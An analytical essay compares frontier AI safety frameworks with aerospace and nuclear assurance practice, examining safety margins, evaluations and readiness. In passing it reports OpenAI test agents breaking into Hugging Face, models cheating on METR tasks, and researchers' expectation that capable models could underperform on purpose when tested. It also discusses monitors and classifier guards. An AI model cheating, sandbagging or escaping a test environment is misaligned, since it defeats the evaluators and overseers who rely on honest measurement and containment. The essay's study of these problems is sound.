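# Do frontier AI safety frameworks borrow aerospace vocabulary without its substance?

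## The charge and the premises it rests on

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which a company that builds the most capable AI models sets out which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic issued its first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. These were voluntary promises, but developers now also write frameworks to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act.

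Companies and regulators write parts of these documents using terms from older fields where errors kill people. Critics think the AI industry has adopted the terms without the engineering behind them. In an AI document, a safety margin is an allowance for error before some limit. Defense in depth means several layers of protection, arranged so that the failure of one does not cause harm. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Readiness is a judgment, against criteria set beforehand, that tests have shown a system works in the conditions it will meet.

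### How a framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the clearest example. It begins with capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add stronger safeguards. OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if, for example, it can automate a whole attack against reasonably well-defended targets. It counts as Critical if, given tools, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help.

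OpenAI then runs automated tests on every covered model. For each test, it sets in advance a score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. If the scores are inconclusive, it can order slower tests, such as laboratory studies or attacks by outside experts. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders.

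If a model crosses a threshold, staff list the plausible ways the harm could occur in the planned release. They match each one with safeguards, and choose how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what level it must reach. The advisory group then makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

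OpenAI applied the procedure publicly in 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it was still testing. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, it classified Astra at that level, making it the first OpenAI model to reach it, and the classification led to stronger safeguards. Between those dates, the company had started rewriting the framework itself, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

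Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the same structure but looser requirements. It now ties each future threshold to an argument that a developer should be able to make, rather than to a fixed list of controls. One such argument is that using or stealing the model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic publishes its own assessment in a Risk Report every three to six months.

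### The argument

Written out in steps, the critics' charge goes like this:

1. In aerospace, each of these terms names a practice with backing, meaning a model of how the system fails, test data, and enforcement by someone who can refuse.
2. AI frameworks use the terms.
3. In AI, the backing is missing.
4. The words earn trust anyway.

Therefore developers and regulators should make the terms good or drop them.

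Critics mostly focus on single terms. For example, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, and safety researchers at the University of York, have criticized the treatment of acceptable risk and of safety cases. The general form of the charge is still useful to set out, because people who reject it reject different parts. Someone who thinks a half-built practice already improves decisions disputes the claim that the backing is simply missing. Others, who think the field is young and will catch up, can grant all four premises and object only to dropping the words.

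### What full backing looks like

The best guide to traditional safety assurance is *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024). Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby work on assurance, the process of justifying trust in critical systems, and were among the first to propose structured safety cases. They reduce the traditional process to eight steps, which run roughly as follows for an autopilot.

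1. **Environment.** Engineers describe the world the autopilot will work in: the airframe, the aerodynamics, the weather, the sensors and how often each one fails, the people.
2. **System requirements.** They state what the autopilot must do in that world, such as hold altitude within a given range. How it will do so comes later.
3. **Hazard analysis.** They search for circumstances in which the environment and the requirements together could lead to harm. The nose pitching down with no command is one.
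4. **Safety requirements.** They write constraints to deal with the hazards, including tolerable failure rates. For the worst events the rate is so low that nobody expects one in the whole life of every aircraft of the type. Defense in depth enters here as a rule: in a civil aircraft, no single fault may bring about a catastrophic failure.
5. **Requirements validation.** They check that the constraints cover all the hazards, and then check again, because a remedy can be a hazard in its own right. A fire suppression system in the electronics bay may itself fail.
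6. **System specification.** They describe how the autopilot will work. Anyone who notices a new danger at this stage sends it back up the chain.
7. **Implementation and verification.** They build it and establish that what they built meets the safety requirements, either by analysis in advance or with monitors that run alongside it.
8. **Assurance case.** They assemble the claims, evidence and argument that all of the above is enough. "Assurance case" is the broader name for a safety case, and it supports a decision on whether the aircraft may enter service.

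The three kinds of backing in the charge appear at different steps in this list. The first five steps mostly concern the model of failure, the test data belong to verification, and enforcement depends on the decision the assurance case is meant to support.

Aviation does not always live up to the list. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, although the methods are quite elementary, mainly code review, static analysis and testing. The failures come from requirements validation, and often begin earlier, in the hazard analysis or the institutions around it. Their example is the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which flight-control software depended on a sensor whose failure the engineers had not properly dealt with as a hazard. So the backing for aerospace terms is a standard that even a major manufacturer can fail to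 meet, in this case with several hundred deaths. This record also suggests that more testing, which AI companies are best at supplying, would strengthen the part of the process where aviation already does well, rather than the harder part, which is working out what could go wrong.

OpenAI's framework contains some of this. Its threat models partly describe an environment and identify hazards. The efficacy level for each safeguard is a partial safety requirement, though the overall standard is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, with no failure rate specified. OpenAI also aims to show that its safeguards address all plausible known routes to severe harm. This resembles requirements validation, but the company describes no method for checking that its list of routes is complete.

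Bloomfield and Rushby give reasons other than carelessness for some of this. A learned model is hard to specify and verify because nobody understands in detail how it works. A general-purpose model is also hard to analyze for hazards, because the hazards lie in the environment and its builder doesn't know where other people will deploy it. They point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, but never software on its own. A framework is mostly about a model, which is closer to the software than to the airplane. These difficulties explain much of the missing backing, but not why a company would use a word whose backing it cannot yet supply.

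Even the proposal that impressed them most, "Guaranteed Safe" AI, deals with only three of the eight steps by their count. This research program pairs a formal safety specification with a world model and a verifier. It leaves out hazard analysis, requirements validation and the assurance case, which they consider the most important and the most failure-prone steps.

### Which words the documents use

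Bloomfield and Rushby also reported that none of the corporate or national frameworks they had examined mentioned guards, diversity or defense in depth. A guard is a separate component that checks the main system while it runs and is simple enough for engineers to be very sure of it. Diversity means developing a second system independently and comparing the results. Instead, they found weak testing and adjustments to the model itself, which reminded them of "the fox guarding the henhouse". They did not list the frameworks they had read, so their 2024 count is hard to recheck. For the current documents, the finding no longer holds in its original form.

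Mitigation no longer consists only of adjusting the model. Anthropic promises "classifier guards", screening models that sit outside the main model and block dangerous exchanges, and OpenAI lists monitors that watch users' requests and the actions of AI agents. These probably would not satisfy Bloomfield and Rushby, who value a guard because engineers can assure it to a far higher standard than the system it guards. A classifier is itself a learned model, with the same opacity on a smaller scale.

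OpenAI has also adopted the term "defense in depth". In the Preparedness Framework, it is a heading in a security appendix, above measures such as network segmentation and data encryption, which protect OpenAI's systems against intruders and leaks. By November 2026, the company was making a much bigger claim. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post on how it contains its models, OpenAI describes defense in depth across four layers of protection and writes that if one layer fails, the others help prevent harm, limit it or raise an alarm. The post followed an incident in July in which OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded from the incident that it should not rely on sandboxing (sealing a model off from outside systems) alone. It also reports in the post that it has introduced safety cases.

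Of the aerospace concepts considered here, only diversity has no counterpart in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's policy. Neither calls for an independently built second system to compare with the first. OpenAI does use the word, but to describe the range of perspectives on its advisory group.

The safety margin came by a different route, through the European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show compliance with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that Code requires signatories to build a safety margin into their judgment of whether a risk is acceptable, and to give details of it in a report to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published to explain how the company's practices line up with such rules, includes the phrase "appropriate safety margins". The phrase does not appear in OpenAI's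 Preparedness Framework, which the company calls the foundation of its approach.

| Document | Version and date | Which of the words appear |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026 | "Classifier guards". "Safety case" only in the changelog, about the 2024 revision. No "safety margin", "readiness" or "defense in depth". |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Version 2, April 15, 2025 | "Defense in depth" as a heading for security controls; "Safeguards case"; "go/no-go decisions". No "safety margin", "readiness" or "safety case". |
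| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 28, 2026 | "Safety margins", in the passages on accepting risk and on mitigations. |
| OpenAI, Managing frontier AI risk (a post, not a framework) | November 18, 2026 | "Defense in depth" and "safety cases". |
| European Commission, Code of Practice, safety chapter | Final version, July 2025 | "Safety margin", as a duty on signatories. |

Google DeepMind also uses the term "safety case". Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reached one of the company's thresholds could go to general release only after a governance body found the safety case adequate.

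AI frameworks do use aerospace terms, but unevenly. "Readiness" appears in neither the Preparedness Framework nor Anthropic's policy, although "go/no-go" is standard launch-control language. Anthropic has hardly any of the vocabulary left. The Code included a duty on safety margins before OpenAI used the phrase the following year, in a document written partly to meet the Code. That order doesn't fit well with the idea that companies adopted the phrase for prestige. If the phrase lacks substance, the people who drafted the duty are partly to blame.

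Word counts are limited evidence, because a company can follow a practice without using the aerospace term for it. Anthropic, for example, demands a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm is unlikely, which closely resembles a safety case. The critics object to companies using the term without following the practice.

### Where the words come from

"Aerospace" is a loose label for this vocabulary. The safety case developed in British nuclear regulation, where a plant's operator had to argue to a licensing authority that the plant was safe. Defense in depth was originally a military idea, meaning successive lines of defense against an attacker, and nuclear engineers later applied it to the barriers between reactor fuel and the public. Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels, the graded sets of protections that organized its earlier policies, on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for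 dangerous pathogens. Readiness has the best claim to be an aerospace word, because NASA has technology readiness levels and flight readiness reviews, but neither Anthropic's policy nor the Preparedness Framework uses it.

Correcting "aerospace" to "high-hazard engineering" in the first premise leaves the charge mostly unchanged, since nuclear engineers also model failures, test, and answer to a regulator. Bloomfield and Rushby draw on both aircraft and reactors to make their case.

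But the origin of a word does affect what a framework must do to justify using it, at least in a couple of places. Biosafety levels are lists of practices and equipment matched to the organism a laboratory handles. A laboratory meets a level by having what is on the list, and nobody expects it to calculate a failure rate. If AI Safety Levels derive from biosafety levels, the fair criticism is that their lists may be the wrong ones. Anthropic has already moved partly away from this approach. It keeps the levels as names for its present protections, but found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid" for future models.

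Information security has also long used "defense in depth" for overlapping controls, without proof that they fail separately. OpenAI's 2025 appendix uses it in that sense, so holding the appendix to the standard of a nuclear reactor would be unfair. In the November 2026 post, however, OpenAI makes the engineering claim, because it relies on the layers to contain a dangerous model when one of them fails. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that "hazard", "risk", "confidence" and "model" have different meanings in different communities. A critic has to establish which meaning a company is relying on before calling the word empty.

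### Whether the words earn trust

The least supported premise in the argument is that aerospace vocabulary earns trust. Companies clearly want trust. OpenAI titles the last chapter of its Preparedness Framework "Building trust" and says there that it wants the public, governments and other companies to be able to trust that it adheres to the framework. That is evidence of an aim, not of an effect on readers. It is plausible that "safety margin" makes readers more confident than "we leave some room for error", but this is still an assumption, and testing it would take something like an experiment with two versions of the same policy.

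A second argument for the same premise doesn't depend on the vocabulary impressing anyone. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is a compliance document. If a regulator accepts the words "appropriate safety margins" with no quantity behind them, the phrase has helped a company keep a product on the market. The public text doesn't show whether this happens, because the details that the Code calls for go to the AI Office, and OpenAI may have supplied them there. Binding law complicates the enforcement part of the charge in a similar way.

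The charge includes a demand to give the borrowed terms substance or drop them. People can accept that demand and still favour borrowing. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, argues for more of it. Aviation, nuclear power, pharmaceuticals and cybersecurity all build in redundancy, monitor continuously and revise their rules as evidence accumulates, and Kasirzadeh thinks AI should borrow systematically from them. One benefit Kasirzadeh expects is less "compliance theatre", because firms would answer to measurable standards. This argument supports giving the terms substance and does not defend borrowing only the words.

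Dropping the aerospace terms would be comparatively easy, and Anthropic's current policy reads well with almost none of them. But the terms make companies' claims easier to question. When a company claims defense in depth, an engineer can ask whether the layers fail independently, and there is a literature on what a good answer looks like. That question is much harder to press when the company claims only "multiple protections". An unbacked technical term may mislead the public, but it also commits the company to a standard that outsiders can look up, and critics lose that standard if they get the term removed.

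## Safety margin: what is measured and how far away the limit is

For a safety margin, the standard that outsiders can look up is a one-line formula. Structural engineers start from the limit load, the largest load they expect a part to meet in service. They multiply it by a factor of safety, which is the required ratio between the load the part must survive and the limit load. The margin of safety is the strength left over once the part has met that requirement. NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) defines it this way:

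margin of safety = strength ÷ (factor of safety × limit load) − 1

A bracket with a limit load of 100 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of ten tonnes, and a required safety factor of 1.5 has to survive 150 kilonewtons. If it breaks at 165, the margin is 165 ÷ 150 − 1, or 0.10, so it is ten percent stronger than the rules require.

A bracket with a margin of zero still passes. It would break at 150, which is 50% more than the highest expected load. The factor of safety provides that allowance for surprises, and the margin is any strength beyond it. AI documents use "safety margin" to mean the allowance itself, so the fair comparison is mostly with the factor of safety.

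### What the calculation needs

Calculating a safety margin requires a shared unit for load and strength, a known load and a known breaking point. Aviation law covers all three. Section 25.303 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) sets the safety factor at 1.5 for transport aircraft, the category that includes airliners. The structure must carry the limit load, the highest load expected in service, without harmful permanent bending, and must carry 1.5 times that load for at least three seconds without failing.

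Regulators also prescribe the loads. eCFR's *Title 14* has separate sections for gusts, one-gear landings, braked rolls, towing and jacking. Manufacturers must check their methods of calculating loads against measurements in flight, unless they can show that the methods are reliable. Manufacturers normally find the breaking point by testing. According to the FAA's *Harmonization of Airworthiness Standards*, an applicant can skip strength testing only by showing that analysis alone is reliable.

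For most metal spacecraft structures, NASA uses a safety factor of 1.4. Its standard sets preconditions, including that "the service environments and limit loads shall be well defined". The agency's technical authority may accept a factor only when the preconditions are met. Multiplying a guessed load by 1.4 therefore doesn't meet the standard, even if the guess is high.

The factor also covers less than many people assume, including some engineers. In *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, Zipay, Modlin and Larsen say it covers loads above the limit load, the extra bending that such loads cause, and parts that come out thinner than the analysis assumed but within tolerance. It is meant for events such as the 1985 dive of a China Airlines Boeing 747, which fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, under forces of up to 5 g, before the captain regained control.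 The factor does not cover mistakes in the structural analysis, poor design, variation in materials or faulty manufacturing. Engineers control those separately, for example by testing enough samples of an alloy to know how weak a piece of it might be.

### The O-ring "safety factor of three"

Aerospace has misused the term too, and the best-known case contributed to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's solid rocket boosters. Hot gas had eroded them on several earlier flights, but the shuttle had returned safely each time.

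Feynman recounts in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* how officials argued that the erosion was tolerable. On one earlier flight, it had reached a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring failed only when cut one full radius deep. Officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three".

The division is correct, but one of its three inputs is missing. It has a unit, erosion depth as a fraction of the radius, and a rough breaking point from a test. It lacks a limit load, which is the most load that engineers expect under all operating conditions. The designers had expected no erosion at all, and one third of a radius was only what had happened on one flight. Erosion varied from flight to flight and from joint to joint, and nobody understood why, so nobody could rule out three times as much on the next flight.

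Feynman compared this with a bridge. If the expected traffic cracks a beam a third of the way through, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. He wrote of the rings that "erosion was a clue that something was wrong", and objected to inferring safety from it.

According to Zipay and colleagues, some Air Force payloads early in the shuttle program had already passed full strength tests but needed modifications before they could fly. Engineers agreed to certify the modifications by analysis alone if they had a factor of safety of 2.0. This was justified because the main structure had already been tested. The number then spread through the shuttle and space station programs, and some engineers came to cite it as a reason for not testing a structure at all. Zipay and colleagues call that unacceptable, and the requirements for a later NASA program stated that no "analysis-only"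 factor of safety exists.

These cases, like the 737 MAX crashes, weaken any version of the charge that assumes aerospace always has the substance behind its vocabulary. But Feynman could say exactly what was wrong with the officials' claim, because "safety factor" already had a definition and their claim did not meet it.

### What the AI documents ask for

Applying the formula to AI requires deciding what counts as load and what counts as strength. For dangerous capabilities, the natural choice for load is the most capability a determined user could get out of a model. Strength is then the capability threshold, because beyond it the company's existing safeguards are no longer enough.

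The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* deals with the safety margin in Measure 4.1. A company defines tiers for each serious risk, in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The margin that the company adds when it judges a risk must "be appropriate for the systemic risk" and must allow for uncertainty about several things:

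- the sources of risk, such as capabilities that improve after the assessment
- the assessment itself, such as tests that failed to draw out everything the model can do, or the past accuracy of similar assessments
- the safeguards, which someone may get around or switch off

The Code sets no minimum safety margin and gives no method for setting one. It also lets a company express its risk estimate as a probability, a score or a word such as "moderate". A company that uses words has no unit for measuring how much of the distance between "moderate" and "critical" it has kept as a margin.

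The Code's safety margin mostly covers things that Zipay and colleagues keep out of the factor of safety. The exception is improvement after the assessment, which is a fair match for a load above the expected maximum. A test that misses a capability is an error of analysis, and a safeguard that fails is closer to bad material or bad manufacturing. Engineers control each of these separately and then apply the factor of safety on top. The Code lets a single margin cover all of them, so a company could count the same margin against several kinds of error, and a reader would have trouble noticing.

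The Code requires a company to give the AI Office the details of its safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would stop holding. Those conditions resemble an aircraft's operating limits. A company that took both duties seriously could supply a number and a unit, but it could also comply with less.

Anthropic used numbers. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in May 2025, and the company has since replaced it, so what follows is history. Under that version, Anthropic gave a model a full assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. Either of two conditions was enough:

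- **Compute.** The model had at least four times the "effective compute" of the earlier one. Effective compute combines raw computing power with better algorithms. A model counts as four times higher if it performs as well as the earlier model would have with four times the training compute.
- **Time.** Six months of improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and similar techniques had accumulated. Anthropic counted these in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect.

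Anthropic's full assessment had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely available techniques. Staff then wrote a report explaining why the threshold was "sufficiently far away", and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether staff had shown this. If staff had not, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

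Here is how these claims compare with an airliner and with the O-rings:

| Claim | Unit | Expected load | Breaking point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner structure, factor of 1.5 | Force | Prescribed in regulations, with methods checked in flight | From tests, or from analysis with a proven record |
| O-ring "safety factor of three" | Depth of erosion | None, since the design expected no erosion | One radius, from a cutting experiment |
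| EU Code, "safety margin" | The company's choice, possibly a verbal scale | The company's own estimate | A tier that the company defines |
| Anthropic 2025, four times effective compute | Effective compute | Roughly known for the model in hand | Unknown in this unit |
| Anthropic 2025, six months | Calendar time | Known from the date of the last assessment | Unknown in this unit |
| Anthropic 2025, "sufficiently far away" | None | Test results and informal forecasts | A threshold described in words |

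The AI claims are weakest in the last column. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and deploy weapons of mass destruction. That concern is sensible and specific enough to debate, but nobody knows how much effective compute separates a given model from that ability, so "four times" can't be expressed as a fraction of that distance.

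A company also can't find this breaking point the way an aircraft maker does, by loading a spare wing until it fails. The equivalent would be to give people the model and see whether they could build the weapon. Developers have to use proxies instead, such as exams, laboratory exercises and simulated tasks, and passing one doesn't prove that the model would enable the harm.

### Evaluations as lower bounds

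The load side has its own problem, which AI researchers call the elicitation gap. This is the difference between what a test gets a model to do and what people can later get the same model to do. Better prompts, extra training and software that lets a model use tools can all raise its performance after the developer has finished testing.

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviews five company frameworks and argues that an evaluation gives only a lower bound on a model's capability. The paper appeared in a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about advanced AI, though the three writers speak for themselves, not the institute. Success shows that a model can do a task, they argue, but failure may only mean that the testers didn't find the right approach. They say several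 frameworks nonetheless treat the result as an upper bound, as though a model that scores below a threshold must have capabilities below it.

Suppose a company sets its limit at 60 percent on some test and its model scores 40. Leaving out any factor of safety, the apparent margin is 60 ÷ 40 − 1, or 0.5. Six months later, users find a better way of prompting the model and it scores 65. The model was capable of exceeding the limit all along, and the margin of 0.5 reflected only how the testers had first prompted it. A margin calculated from the tested score is therefore the largest the true margin could be, but a safety engineer needs to know the smallest it could be.

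Collman and colleagues cite chain-of-thought prompting as evidence that tests can miss some of a model's abilities. Getting models to reason in steps before answering brought out abilities that people had believed the models lacked. Collman and colleagues also expect highly capable models to be able to underperform on purpose when they recognize a test, which an aircraft wing cannot do. If that is right, the gap between measured and actual ability could be widest for the models where it matters most, and past gaps would be a poor guide to the next one.

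One of their methods is to insert words into company sentences. Where Anthropic wrote that a set of safeguards "is appropriate for all of our current models", they insert "we believe". The added words mark the claim as a judgment, comparable to a load that an engineer has assumed rather than measured.

The reviewed versions date from December 2023 to March 2025, and the companies have since replaced them. Even then, the objection was somewhat unfair to Anthropic. Under its policy, staff were to test models without the safety training that could hide their abilities, and to consider what a realistic attacker could add through fine-tuning, tools and expert prompting. In a footnote, the company said that it included "headroom" in case someone modified or stole the model in the following months, and admitted that estimating such effects was very difficult. Anthropic had allowed for the elicitation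 gap but had no measurement of how much headroom was enough.

OpenAI's current practice of testing a model that rarely refuses should narrow the gap between measured and actual capability, but no amount of testing can show that the gap is zero, under any version of a framework. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* evidently reflects this, since it lists "under-elicitation" among the things a safety margin must take into account.

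A correctly scored test gives a lower bound on a model's ability to do the tasks in the test, but not on its ability to cause harm. A model may answer every question in a biology exam correctly and still be little use to someone in a real laboratory, so the test would overstate the danger. Collman and colleagues note that evaluations can raise false alarms as well as miss things. Because a score can overstate or understate the danger, the margin is even less certain than their objection suggests.

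### A measure that won't hold still

Testers may also be unable to agree on the score itself, which would add to both problems, as a measurement from June 2026 shows. METR, the nonprofit that introduced the idea of responsible scaling policies, measures AI systems by their time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in 50% of attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. It is one of the few measures of general AI ability with a natural unit, so it is a good candidate for a real safety margin.

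METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. METR did not consider the figures robust.

Suppose a regulator had set a limit of 100 hours and required a safety factor of 1.5, which none has. At a load of 11.3 hours, the margin is about 4.9, so the model passes with room for several more generations of progress. At 71 hours the margin is −0.06, and the model narrowly fails. At 270 hours it is −0.75, and the model fails by a lot. The choice of scoring rule changes the load by a factor of 24, far more than a safety factor of 1.5 can cover.

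An unstable measure can still help decide when a model needs a closer look. Anthropic's 2025 policy set a checkpoint for AI research ability: whether a model could carry out a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic deliberately placed it short of the real threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and treated a model that had not reached the checkpoint as safely below the threshold too. All three of METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are above eight hours, so the disagreement over cheating makes little difference to whether such a model deserves the closer look that the checkpoint called for. But it greatly affects the estimate of the margin, which is the distance to the next limit.

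### Are months and compute good enough?

A defender of the AI frameworks can point out that months and effective compute are measurable, so anyone can check whether a company retested its model on time. A retesting rule also limits how far a developer can develop a model between tests, which makes it stronger than a promise to leave "appropriate" room.

This is right, but it describes an inspection interval, which aviation also uses. Airliner structures develop fatigue cracks, and engineers schedule inspections to find them while they are still harmless. To set the interval, engineers need to know the smallest crack an inspector can find, the size at which a crack makes the part fail, and how fast a crack grows from the first size to the second.

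Anthropic's version set an interval between assessments but gave little information about the rest of the margin. The full assessment was supposed to include forecasts of how much test results would improve before the next round. Anthropic described these forecasts as informal and hoped to improve them until it could rely on them to judge risk. Good forecasts would have let Anthropic express "sufficiently far away" in units, as more than six months or a fourfold increase in compute from the threshold.

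A fixed calendar interval also doesn't provide a fixed safety margin. With six months between assessments, an ability that doubles every eight months grows by a factor of about 1.7, while one that doubles every four months grows by a factor of about 2.8. A company that keeps the same interval while progress speeds up is therefore accepting more risk, even if its policy hasn't changed. Measuring the interval in compute avoids some of this problem, but abilities may not rise smoothly with compute. Collman and colleagues make this criticism of OpenAI's 2023 framework, which called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Nobody knows how often a developer must test to catch every important change, and a dangerous ability could appear between rounds.

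So the buffers deserve credit as a schedule for testing. As margins they fail, for lack of a known distance to the limit.

### Where 1.5 came from

The other reply, which is more awkward for the critics, is that aerospace's own number for its safety margin is partly a convention, so AI companies shouldn't have to derive theirs from first principles. The history mostly supports this.

Muller and Schmid wrote in *Factor of Safety* (1978) that the origin of the 1.5 factor was largely unknown, even to engineers who used it often. Designers had always left a margin. In 1900 Wilbur Wright told his father that he was building his machine to hold about five times his weight and testing every piece. By the 1920s, American designers believed that their aircraft had a safety factor of about 2 over the largest probable load. Muller and Schmid called this "more of an opinion", based on limited data.

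In a 1924 test, James Doolittle recorded 7.8 g when he sharply pulled up a pursuit plane with a design strength of 8.5 g. The safety factor was supposed to be 2, but in that maneuver it was about 1.09. The Army later raised the design strength for pursuit planes to 12 g.

The Air Corps introduced the 1.5 factor in 1930, at first only for loads on the tail, and made it a formal design requirement in 1934. According to Zipay and colleagues, engineers had noticed that aircraft with an implied factor of 1.5 were flying safely. They say the number has no single origin, and they reject a popular story that it came from the ratio between the load that breaks an aluminum alloy and the load that permanently bends it, because the factor was in use before that alloy was.

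NASA's safety factor of 1.4 came from an Air Force study for a single rocket, the booster for the planned X-20 spaceplane. The study paired it with a second factor of 1.1 against permanent bending. NASA adopted the 1.4 but lowered the second factor to 1.0, which removed that margin. In the 1990s, a working group of NASA engineers settled on 1.4 as the agency's minimum by consensus judgment.

The reply is right about the number itself. Nobody should reject an AI safety margin merely because a committee chose the figure. If the EU's AI Office required models to stay below half of some threshold, the "half" would be about as well justified as the aircraft safety factor of 1.5 was in 1930.

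The reply doesn't address the quantities that the safety factor multiplies. The Air Corps chose its factor after a decade of measuring loads in flight, and applied it to structures whose strength engineers could test. When NASA accepted a lower factor, it added other protections, including launch-day software updates to limit loads during ascent and instruments to check the structural models against flight data.

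With data like that, engineers can estimate the effect of a conventional safety factor. Zipay and colleagues give a simplified method, which assumes that loads follow a bell curve and that every part breaks exactly at its required strength. If the limit load is three standard deviations from the mean, a factor of 1.5 puts the breaking point at 4.5, and the chance that a load exceeds it is about 3 in a million. A factor of 1.4 puts it at 4.2, and the chance is about 13 in a million. The assumptions are crude, and Zipay and colleagues offer the method only as an illustration. But even this estimate requires a load distribution, and nobody has one for what users will get out of an AI model.

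A developer could start collecting similar data by rerunning its old tests on its old models every few months, using the newest prompting methods and tools, and recording how far the scores rise. The Code's mention of "historical accuracy of similar assessments" suggests this approach. If no model had ever gained more than 80 percent on its original score, a regulator might require a margin large enough for scores to double. That margin would be about as crude as those used in aviation in the 1920s, and it would fail if a model hid its abilities. It would still be based on measured score increases, with a unit and a published record that outsiders could check.

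NASA sets higher safety factors for materials whose strength is harder to predict. The factor for metal is 1.4. For glass on robotic missions, it is 3.0 with testing, and 5.0 where the glass holds no pressure and engineers rely on analysis alone. An AI model is more like glass than metal in this respect, so its developer would probably have to leave a large margin. Projects that skip strength tests on metal structures also generally have to use larger factors, but under NASA's standard a larger factor "does not by itself justify a 'no-test' approach". They must also give an engineering reason for trusting the analysis, such as a close match to a structure that has already passed its tests.

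## Readiness: what tests can show before a system is used

NASA's rule against "no-test" approaches leaves open how much testing is enough. Engineers answer that by judging whether a system is ready, and that judgment has three conditions. The criteria must be fixed before the results come in, the evidence must come from conditions close to those of real use, and the decision must be recorded so that outsiders can later find out who judged the system ready and on what grounds.

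NASA's technology readiness levels mostly measure how realistic the conditions are in which a technology has been shown to work. At level 1, researchers have observed the basic principle behind a device. At level 6, a prototype has worked in an environment relevant to the mission, such as a chamber that imitates space. At level 9, the finished system has worked on a real mission. Managers and contractors decide whether a vehicle is ready to fly in a separate flight readiness review, held shortly before launch. They go through the tests, analyses and unsolved problems before certifying the vehicle.

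These reviews did not prevent the loss of Challenger. Feynman found that officials kept relaxing the review criteria to fit the latest result, as they did with the O-rings.

### What has to be ready

The closest word to "readiness" in the AI frameworks is "preparedness", which is in the title of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It describes the company, which tracks dangerous abilities and prepares for them as a town prepares for floods. It does not mean that the models have passed an inspection.

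The frameworks call for readiness judgments, but seldom about whether a model does its job reliably, which is what NASA would ask of a rocket engine. A developer asks whether the model is capable enough to be dangerous and, if so, whether its safeguards are ready. The developer hopes the model will fail the capability tests and the safeguards will pass theirs. Half-hearted testing makes both results more likely, because a tester who gives up early will find neither the dangerous ability nor the way around the safeguards.

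AI companies have some evidence for two of the three conditions. OpenAI sets its indicator scores and the level each safeguard must reach in advance. Anthropic publishes its judgments. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already generally available. The company had assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk, meaning risk from the model's own conduct, and it found no new concerning properties of that kind in Opus 5.

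Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that democratic institutions should decide how much risk is acceptable, and they object that AI developers have taken over that role. This is a serious objection to who sets the criteria, but a company can still set its own criteria in advance and stick to them. Evidence from realistic conditions is harder to supply, and arithmetic limits how much anyone can collect.

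### Three divided by n

Suppose testers attack a safeguard n times and it holds every time. The safeguard may still have a failure rate above zero, and a standard calculation shows how high the rate could be. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the starting point. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n trials is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible:

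(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

To claim a failure rate below 1 in 100 with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 300 trials without a failure. If the true rate were higher, 300 trials would all succeed less than one time in twenty. Claiming a rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

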